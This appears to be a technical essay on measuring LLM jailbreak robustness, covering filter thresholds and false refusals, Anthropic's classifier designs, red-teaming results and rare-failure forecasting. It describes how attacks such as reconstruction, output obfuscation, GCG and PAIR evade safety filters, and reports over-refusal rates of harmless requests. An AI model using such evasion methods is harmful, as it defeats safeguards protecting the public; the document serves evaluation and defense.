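When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, a filter may still block the answer. With a stricter threshold, any filter will catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests. Catching more attacks without blocking more harmless requests is harder, and published results often don't make clear which of the two a developer has achieved.

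### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose a filter gives each request a score $s$ and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Its catch rate $t$ and false refusal rate $f$ are

$$t(\tau) = \Pr[s \ge \tau \mid \text{harmful}], \qquad f(\tau) = \Pr[s \ge \tau \mid \text{harmless}].$$

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ raises both the share of attacks blocked and the share of harmless requests refused. The pairs of rates for all possible thresholds form a curve, and the developer picks a point on it by choosing a threshold. Blocking more attacks without refusing more harmless requests requires a filter that gives a better curve by separating harmful from harmless requests more accurately.

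In an invented example, a filter's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, and the filter catches 95% of harmful requests with a false refusal rate of 0.38%. Raising the threshold until the false refusal rate is 0.05% would lower the catch rate to 85%, tripling the number of harmful requests missed. To catch 95% with a false refusal rate of 0.05%, the filter would need to separate the means of the two curves by 4.9 standard deviations instead of 4.3.

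Even very low false refusal rates produce many false refusals, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are harmful and the filter catches 95 of them:

| False refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 95 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |

If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, the last column is

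$$\Pr[\text{harmful} \mid \text{blocked}] = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000.

A filter can be worth having even if nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless. A filter that refuses 0.05% of harmless requests blocks about 53 of them for each harmful one it catches, and at 0.38% it blocks about 400. Either ratio may be acceptable for stopping help with a chemical weapon, but not for stopping a rude joke.

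The added refusals also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their 2025 filters increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so a chemistry student would see an increase far above the 0.38% average.

### Risk and false refusals in 26 models

In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in 26 models from 2024 and 2025. Red-teamers wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. They paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic and four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain.

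Three language models answer these questions by majority vote, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. It therefore reflects how much harmful detail the answers contain as well as how often the model complies. The false refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model declines. Some of the results were:

| Model | Risk score | False refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
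| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 17.2 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning | 19.6 | 4.0 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, later version | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.1 | 0.6 |

(The paper's abstract gives R1's false refusals as 0.06%, which is impossible with 500 prompts.)

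Models with lower risk scores usually refused more harmless prompts. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, false refusals fell by 18 percentage points while the risk score nearly tripled, so Anthropic seems mainly to have chosen a different balance between the two. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning had half the risk score of 3.7 Sonnet and refused only one more harmless prompt out of 500, which looks like an improvement in the trade-off itself. Claude Opus 4 did better than 3.7 Sonnet on both measures.

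The comparison probably makes the Claude 4 models look somewhat better than they are, because the red-teamers fitted their attacks to older models. They finished writing the prompts in April 2025, after testing them on the models then available, and Anthropic released Claude 4 in May.

A strict model also protects the public less if attackers can use other models. Knight and colleagues calculated that someone who picked the most compliant of the models for each prompt would reach a risk score of 89.

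### Is there a free lunch?

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that letting less harm through necessarily makes a guardrail slower, less useful or more prone to false refusals. They compared ten existing guardrails with four general-purpose models told to act as filters, using instructions that were simple, detailed, or detailed with step-by-step reasoning.

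The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and SAGE and WildJailbreak are collections of attacks. All the figures describe systems from early 2025:

| Guardrail | PHTest | SAGE | WildJailbreak | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.897 | 0.636 | 1.0 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.928 | 0.978 | 0.917 | 0.7 |
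| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.778 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed | 0.957 | 0.967 | 0.862 | 0.6 |
| Mistral Large, simple | 0.951 | 0.961 | 0.782 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large, step by step | 0.825 | 0.979 | 0.842 | 8.7 |

These F1 scores make false refusals look rarer than they are. If every prompt in a set is harmless, a filter with an F1 score of $F$ accepted a share $F/(2-F)$ of them. Mistral, which scored 0.825, would then have wrongly rejected about 30% of the PHTest prompts.

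Azure's filter accepted every harmless prompt in PHTest but missed nearly all the attacks in SAGE. Mistral's step-by-step filter caught more of the attacks in both attack collections, but it was slow and refused many harmless prompts.

Detailed instructions raised Gemini's score on all five collections of attacks in the study and never lowered its score on a collection of harmless requests by more than 0.006. They added less than a fifth of a second per attack. A developer who moves the threshold of a fixed filter can't avoid a trade-off, but one who changes the filter itself can sometimes block more attacks while refusing almost no additional harmless requests.

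The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails that scored well in the comparison.

### Anthropic's input and output filters of 2025

Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented attempt to improve this trade-off in a commercial system. To train the first pair, Sharma and colleagues wrote a list of forbidden and permitted topics, called a constitution. A language model wrote example conversations from the list, and other programs translated, paraphrased and disguised them. The permitted topics, such as school chemistry, help train the filters to allow harmless requests.

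An estimated 183 active participants attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours. None submitted a universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. At that rate, it would refuse 4.4 million of the 10 million requests in the example above.

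The 0.38% figure comes from a later version with smaller filters, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false refusals below fixed limits. This version blocked 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but people had not spent thousands of hours attacking it.

The 0.38% increase in refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 conversations. With a sample of this size, the true increase could easily be anywhere between about 0.2% and 0.55%.

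Sharma and colleagues also have direct evidence that the trade-off curve can improve. At a fixed false refusal rate, larger filters and filters trained on more data caught more attacks. Including more kinds of disguise in the training examples generally helped too. We would expect these results if limited capacity and limited data cause part of the trade-off.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

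*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two classes of attack that further testing of the pair exposed. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately and leave the model to put them together. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that only someone who has seen the prompt can understand it.

These attacks exploited the fact that one filter checked only the prompt and the other only the answer. Suppose the same answer $y$ is harmless after prompt $x_1$ but harmful after prompt $x_2$, because $x_2$ gives its words a second meaning. The output filter must block $y$ in both cases or in neither, whatever its threshold. The input filter checks $x_2$ without the model's answer. If $x_2$ looks harmless enough, both filters let the exchange through, although either might have blocked it if given both the prompt and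 the answer.

Without the filters, the model might well have answered a plainer attack, so the filters did not create this weakness. They made attackers use disguises, which can make the model's answers less accurate. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The large difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

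Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring the prompt and the growing answer together as the model writes. It needed no special training, because the existing input filter worked well when researchers also gave it the answer. It took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of input and output filters, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

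To compare the two designs, the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations and paid people to attack them. A vulnerability counted as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

The old pair had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. The rate per attempt was therefore about half as high, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, one would expect

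$$13 \times \frac{226}{695} \approx 4.2$$

vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. Allowing for the uncertainty in the old rate makes it about one time in four. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

The exchange classifier also appeared to take longer to break. Four attacks on the old pair of classifiers worked on all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

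### Cascades and probes

The next step was to reduce the compute the system needed. In a cascade, a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can have many false alarms because an alarm only triggers a second check.

If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange and the first passes on a share $e$, the average cost is

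$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. It therefore accounted for $0.33/(0.33+0.10) \approx 77\%$ of the total compute, so further reductions had to come mainly from that stage.

The final system replaces that stage with an activation probe. As the protected model writes, it computes activations at every layer anyway. The probe multiplies them by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and turns the result into a probability of harm at each token $t$:

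$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

For a model with 27 billion weights, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion weights.

Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful answer can begin exactly like a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared beginning. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and weighted the error at each position in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$.

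Positions where the probe detects no sign of harm then get almost no weight, so the probe can give the shared beginning a low score. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm can cut off the whole answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks. That was nearly as good as the larger separate classifier, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers.

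In the production version, the probe checks everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. A separate classifier then reads those exchanges, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The four systems compare as follows:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on production traffic | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
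| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, which used the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the pair. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

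### A better curve or a different point

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the newer implementation of the input and output pair refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Measured from there, the drop is about a third, or from 7,300 refusals to 5,000 in the example of 10 million requests. The measurements also come from different periods, and the 0.05% was measured over a month in December 2025 when the system ran on live traffic without blocking anything.

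The switch from the two old filters to the exchange classifier is the best evidence that the trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests can be improved. Serious vulnerabilities became rarer per attempt, and refusals on production traffic fell by nearly half. A stricter threshold on the old filters could not have done both. The exchange classifier also has information that neither old filter had.

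It is less clear that the production system is more robust than the cascade. Its vulnerability rate is lower, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%, so some of the difference could come from a stricter threshold. The difference could also be luck, because at the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce only 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The production system clearly uses less compute, by a factor of eight.

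The three newer systems together had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 18.6 expected at the earlier pair's rate. If the newer systems were no better than that pair, a result this favourable would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. The later tests were also harder on the systems in some ways, because the researchers raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. But the researchers also replaced half of the questions, so attempts in different rounds are not strictly comparable.

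In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no one found a universal jailbreak that got the production system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. The bounty programme had also found no such jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. That finding is not about the production system, but it shows that a bounty programme can miss attacks that better-equipped attackers will find. Independent tests of deployed systems are therefore important evidence.

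Sharma and colleagues also recommend checking whether a new version that looks better overall has become especially vulnerable to one type of jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the total number of serious vulnerabilities for each system without dividing them by type, so larger gains against some types could hide a new weakness to another.

Even so, these results differ from those of CHASE, which resisted attacks better but refused many more requests for harmless fiction. Anthropic's newer filters let through fewer serious attacks per attempt and also refused less often.

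### When layers fail together

How much a second filter helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes and on how the system combines their verdicts. Take two invented filters that each miss 5% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones:

| Rule for blocking | Mistakes | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | Independent | 0.25% | 1.99% |
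| Either filter can block | Identical | 5% | 1% |
| Both must agree | Independent | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Both must agree | Identical | 5% | 1% |

A simple cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. If the stages make mistakes independently, they rarely flag the same harmless request, so false refusals nearly disappear, but more attacks get through. Anthropic's cascade limits the number of missed attacks by giving the first stage a low threshold for sending exchanges to the second, because any harmful exchange the first stage doesn't send on reaches the user.

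Sharma and colleagues' tests suggest how much real layers overlap. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with refusal training alone, 2% with an input filter added, and 0.5% with an output filter as well. The output filter thus stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded without it, although attacks designed to get past both filters would succeed more often.

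The probe and the separate classifier also disagreed more about which exchanges were harmful than two separate classifiers did. The probe takes the protected model's activations as input, while the classifier takes the text. But the researchers measured this disagreement on old attacks that weren't designed to defeat the probe.

The layers still share several sources of error. The probe learned from much the same synthetic conversations as the classifiers, and its labels came from another classifier of the same family. If the constitution leaves out a dangerous topic, or the labels treat some kind of harmful answer as safe, every layer may learn the same mistake. Adding more filters trained the same way would then use more compute but do little to correct it.

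Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to training. During red-teaming of Sharma and colleagues' prototype, a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the filter had flagged an answer, which made it appear that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

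## Measuring failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests

Most published tests use a few hundred prompts, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand requests usually won't appear in them. These tests can't show whether robustness training made such a failure more or less common. Even when testers made hundreds of thousands of attempts against Anthropic's newer filters, they found so few serious vulnerabilities that chance could explain much of the difference between the filters.

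### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent tests, it passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit for $p$ is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests.

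Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure takes even more tests. Suppose robustness training doubles a failure rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. A developer would need about 235,000 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for failures that training has moved elsewhere.

### Forecasting from repeated attempts

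Even a rare failure can become likely when attackers can keep trying. If a model fails each attempt independently with probability $p$, its chance of failing at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A model with $p = 0.0001$ would pass a 300-prompt test 97% of the time, but it would fail at least once in 10,000 attempts about 63% of the time. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the AI safety company Gray Swan already reports how often attackers compromise an AI agent within 15 attacks.

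When some requests are harder to unlock than others, putting the average chance per attempt into the formula always overstates the share of requests that an attacker unlocks, because successes are concentrated on the easy ones. Suppose the average chance is still 0.0001, but one request in 100 has a 1% chance and the rest have none. After 10,000 attempts at each request, the attacker has unlocked 1% of the requests instead of the 63% given by the formula.

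A better forecast starts from the share of requests that still hold after $N$ attempts each,

$$S(N) = \big\langle (1-p_b)^N \big\rangle_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the chance of success on request $b$ and the brackets mean an average over requests. For large $N$, this depends almost entirely on the requests with the smallest $p_b$, which short tests measure worst. A common assumption is that the share of requests with a chance below $p$ shrinks in proportion to $p^a$. Then $S(N)$ is proportional to $N^{-a}$, a power law, and every doubling of the attempts cuts the remaining share by the same factor.

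Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent $a$ is not constant. The paper borrows a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which a particle escapes from a trap by chance and takes longer to escape from a deeper one. If an attacker makes random variation $a$ of harmful request $b$, the chance of a harmful answer is

$$p_{b,a} = \min\big(1,\; e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\big).$$

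Here $\alpha_b$ is the request's basic resistance, $\eta_{b,a}$ is an extra resistance that differs from one variation to the next, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Five numbers describe how these resistances vary across requests.

When an attacker samples one answer per variation, only the average over variations matters, so each request has a single effective barrier $E_b = -\ln \langle p_{b,a}\rangle_a$. Biroli finds that these barriers roughly follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Very small values of $p_b$ are therefore rarer than under a power law, and the exponent keeps growing with the number of attempts. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred.

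To test the forecasts, Biroli fitted them to at most 100 variations per request and predicted the results for up to 10,000. The tests used two Qwen models and 400 harmful requests, with three ways of deciding which answers were harmful. The table gives the factor by which each forecast missed the share of requests still holding:

| Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Trap model | 1.05 to 1.23 times |
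| Method of Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), which leads to a power law | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Power law fitted directly | 1.4 to 20 times |

The trap model also predicted results for requests it was not fitted on, but it applies only to attacks that make independent random changes. An attack such as PAIR, which learns from each refusal, would not follow the same curve. In most of the experiments, Biroli added noise directly to the numbers that represent the prompt, which requires access to the language model's weights.

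The size of the test set can also distort a forecast. Biroli shows that in any finite set, the remaining share starts to fall exponentially once only the hardest request is left, because the curve then describes that request alone. Others had reported this fall, which looks as if the model's defences gave way. The change comes later in larger sets.

The spread of the barriers matters as much as their average. Take two invented models with the same median chance of 1.2% per attempt ($\mu = 4.4$) but different spreads, both within the range that Biroli measured:

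| Spread of barriers | Unlocked after 10 attempts | Unlocked after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 13% | 99.9% |
| $\sigma = 1.8$ | 24% | 92.5% |

The first model looks safer after 10 attempts and the second after 1,000. If robustness training changed the spread, developers could correctly report that it made a model either safer or less safe, depending on how many attempts they used in testing.

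In Biroli's comparison, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B had $\mu = 0.72$ and $\sigma = 0.32$, and the version trained to follow instructions and refuse had $\mu = 4.40$ and $\sigma = 1.76$. The typical chance of a harmful answer fell from about 49% to 1.2% per attempt, but the protection became much more uneven. Biroli chose the noise strength separately for each model, so the numbers are not exactly comparable.

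Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme-value forecasts, which extrapolate from the prompts most likely to produce a failure. Suppose that, among 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a failure probability above $10^{-8}$, ten above $10^{-6}$ and one above $10^{-4}$. A developer who sampled one answer to each would almost certainly see no failures. But in this pattern the highest probability rises a hundredfold with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should fail about 1% of the time and the worst of 100,000 nearly always.

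This works only if the worst prompts in deployment come from the same tail as the worst prompts in the test. If the danger is a rare format that none of the 1,000 test prompts used, the probabilities measured on those prompts contain no information about it.

### Measuring the answers a model didn't give

Probabilities as small as $10^{-8}$ are out of reach of sampling, but a developer can calculate some of them from the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, use this for what they call bounded continuation analysis. The quantity they want is the total probability of all harmful continuations $y$ of a prompt $x$:

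$$H(x) = \sum_{y \,\text{harmful}} P(y \mid x).$$

There are far too many possible continuations to check them all, so the method keeps at most the two most likely tokens at each step and stops after eight tokens. That leaves no more than 256 continuations per prompt. A language model labels each one, and the score is the sum of the probabilities of those labeled harmful.

They applied this to 100 harmful requests and four open models that had refused every one. They then tried 18 known jailbreak templates and used the highest score among them for each request:

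| Model | Failures, plain requests | Harmful probability, plain | Requests unlocked by any template | Harmful probability, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |

Mistral's refusals of plain requests were much less secure than those of the other three models, although the success rate was the same. The first column exaggerates the contrast because it counts only one answer per request, generated by choosing the most likely token at every step. Ordinary users get answers with some randomness, and sampling ten of these per request would probably have revealed Mistral's weakness too.

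The method should be most useful for probabilities too small to measure by sampling, but it is also least reliable for them. The tree leaves out any harmful answer that starts with the third most likely token, so the true probability of a harmful answer can be higher than the score. Eight tokens also show little more than whether the model has begun to comply, and some models stop complying later.

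Even so, the scores predicted real failures fairly well. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and a different judge model graded them. The rank correlation between score and failure rate ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models. Choosing the highest-scoring template for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as choosing one at random.

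The scores can also guide a search. Kapoor and colleagues modified TAP, an attack that branches through many rewrites, by using their own score instead of the usual judge to decide which rewrites to keep. Against one 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the usual search succeeded in 64% of runs and the new one in 73%, while at least one of the two succeeded in 82%. The 82% figure comes from twice as much searching, so a fair comparison would also run the usual search twice.

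### What an attack costs

Another way to compare two models that both eventually fail is to measure how much computation an attack takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the arithmetic operations. Running a model with $N$ weights on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, and they add up the operations for the target, the judge, any attacking model and any gradient calculations. They then plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of operations per request.

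One of their comparisons comes close to a test for moved failures. They attacked Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of it with extra reinforcement learning for safety, in three ways. Each attack had at most ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests, and the costs are in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Success, ordinary | Success, SafeRL | Cost of 50% success, ordinary | Cost of 50% success, SafeRL |
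|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (gradient search) | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189 |
| PAIR (rewriting by a language model) | 98% | 75% | 31 | 45 |
| Jailbreak templates | 86% | 83% | 21 | 25 |

Safety training made rewriting attacks less successful, but it raised the success rate of gradient attacks from 36% to 67%. That increase is far larger than the uncertainty of about two percentage points across ten runs.

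Ten steps is very short for GCG, though, since its default is 500. The ordinary model might also give way to a longer search, in which case the training made an existing weakness easier to exploit rather than creating a new one. For an attacker who cares only about effort, SafeRL is slightly harder to break, because templates take the least effort on both models and take slightly more on SafeRL. The gradient attack matters mainly to people who have the model's weights.

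Other training stages also had uneven effects. In the Tulu 3 family, the version trained only to imitate good answers resisted all three attacks best. The success rate of template attacks rose from 50% for that version to 67% after preference optimisation and 90% after another round of reinforcement learning. Those later stages served general purposes, so the increase is a side effect of ordinary training and only weak evidence about robustness training.

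Counting operations leaves out human work, such as the time someone spent inventing a template that now takes almost no computation to use. Attacks on models this small also need little computing time. A ten-step GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics chip, or about one to three minutes per request.

For commercial systems, a more useful figure is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched a public ranking in July with estimates of this cost. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how its testers combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The testers found no universal jailbreak for two models, and FAR.AI estimated that finding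 one would cost more than $14,200.

That limit is too high by the usual 95% standard. A search that finds no successes is consistent with an average of up to three per search of that size, so the lower limit on the cost should be about a third as much, or $4,700. The limit also applies only to this kind of search, which FAR.AI calls basic.

The same correction applies to hours of human effort. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's production filters without finding a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with a rate as high as one per 570 hours. Hours are also harder to compare than attempts, because a skilled tester who knows the system gets further in an hour than a beginner.

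### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

None of these measures captures how much harm an attack makes possible. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to researchers who bring them a jailbreak, but often dispute its severity and set their own deadlines for a fix.

In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. It adds up scores for four things:

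- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it.

If the first score is zero, the rating is zero regardless of the other scores. Reviewers may raise the final level but not lower it. For example, they may raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

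The Frontier Model Forum's November draft uses almost the same four components and scores each from zero to three. The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and the total gives a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, the forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

Both scales measure the attacker's gain relative to the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have rated as serious if it had made a model find the flaw before anyone else could, but one that makes a model find it today rates zero because every scanner detects it.

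Rating a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix it, but it makes comparisons over time harder. If a developer rates one version of a model in 2026 and the next in 2027, the ratings may fall only because other tools have improved. To tell whether robustness training made the remaining failures worse, reviewers would have to rate both versions against the same set of tools.

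### Why the same model gets different scores

A judge's errors matter more as real failures become rarer. If a judge wrongly flags a share $e$ of safe answers and catches a share $t$ of harmful ones, the observed failure rate is

$$pt + (1-p)\,e.$$

If a model fails on one in 10,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones, about 98% of the recorded failures are safe answers.

Real automated judges are often much worse than that. When Biroli ran two on the same answers from a small Qwen model, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. In a blind check of 500 answers, people agreed with 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of HarmBench's.

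People also rated as harmful 3% of the answers that both judges had passed. Both judges passed about 95% of all answers, so the harmful answers they missed may have outnumbered Granite's correct flags by more than four to one. The 3% is uncertain, with a range from 1% to 9%. The forecasts held up under either judge because each judge was consistent with itself, but the failure rates they predict are not rates of real harm.

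A bad judge can also make similar models look different. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) first counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least 50 characters and contained no phrase from a list of standard refusals. By that measure, attacks seemed to succeed 16.8% of the time on Llama 3 and 40.8% on Llama 3.1. When a language model judged the content instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

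One cause was that the list used straight apostrophes and missed refusals written with curly ones, which accounted for at least 49 of Llama 3.1's 102 apparent successes. Someone who took these for two stages of safety training would have concluded that the later stage did serious damage. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet checked the second judge against human labels either.

Test sets add their own errors. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often use a smaller selection. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the true success rate could be from 42% to 58%. Many of the prompts are also short and repetitive. If a set of 300 consists of 30 groups of ten near-copies, and the prompts within each group always get the same result, the set provides only 30 independent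 tests. If no attacks succeed on that set, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 10%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent prompts would give.

Small technical choices also affect the measured success rate of an attack. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as the formatting around the prompt and the precision of the weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt.

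The content of the system prompt can matter even more. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared attacks against seven open models in their standard settings, then replayed them after giving each model one of five system prompts describing a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while a different attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. Without an attack, the models refused every harmful request under every prompt, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference.

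Park and colleagues stress that at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. Chance alone would produce about the same count. If the standard setting were no different from the other five, at least one of the five would have a higher rate in about five cases out of six, or 17 or 18 of 21. The size of the changes is better evidence that context matters. Whether a personality raised or lowered the rate depended on the combination, so no single personality made models safe or unsafe.

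### A comparison that could show a trade-off

The cleanest way to test whether robustness training has moved failures elsewhere is to compare copies of one base model with and without that training. The copy without it should get the same amount of ordinary training. The comparison needs several pairs, because two runs of the same training can also produce different weaknesses.

The two copies should then refuse the same number of harmless requests, or the more cautious one will look safer everywhere. With a filter, the developer can adjust the threshold until the numbers match. Refusal training has no threshold, so the developer would have to train several versions with different amounts of harmless data and compare those with matching false refusal rates. The rates should also match within each subject, because two models could have the same overall rate even if one refuses most harmless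 requests for fiction and almost no other harmless requests. Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject, as Knight and colleagues do, helps to check this.

For common perturbations, a few thousand typos and paraphrases should be enough. For rare failures, the developer could list unusual conditions in advance, such as formats, languages, system prompts and multi-step tasks, and test each one separately. Twenty conditions with 300 tests each would take 6,000 tests per copy, far fewer than the 235,000 that random sampling would need. At the 5% significance level, about one of the twenty conditions would show a difference by chance, so the developer would need to retest any difference with new prompts.

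A list of test conditions will miss any that nobody thought of, so attackers would also search each copy of the model for failures, using equal attempts and compute, and test whatever they find in one copy on the other. People who don't know which copy produced an answer should grade the flagged answers and a sample of the rest.

Benchmarks of finished models can't show whether safety training caused a weakness. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, found that all 39 models it tested scored worse for safety under jailbreak attack than without it, but the weaknesses may have been there before any safety training.

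Several existing studies meet some of the requirements:

| Study | Same starting model | False refusals | Search for attacks | Tests beyond standard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehghaghi and colleagues, Qwen3 pair | Yes | Not matched | Equal, but short | None |
| Lan and colleagues, R2D2 | Yes | Measured, unequal | Fresh attacks on one copy only | None |
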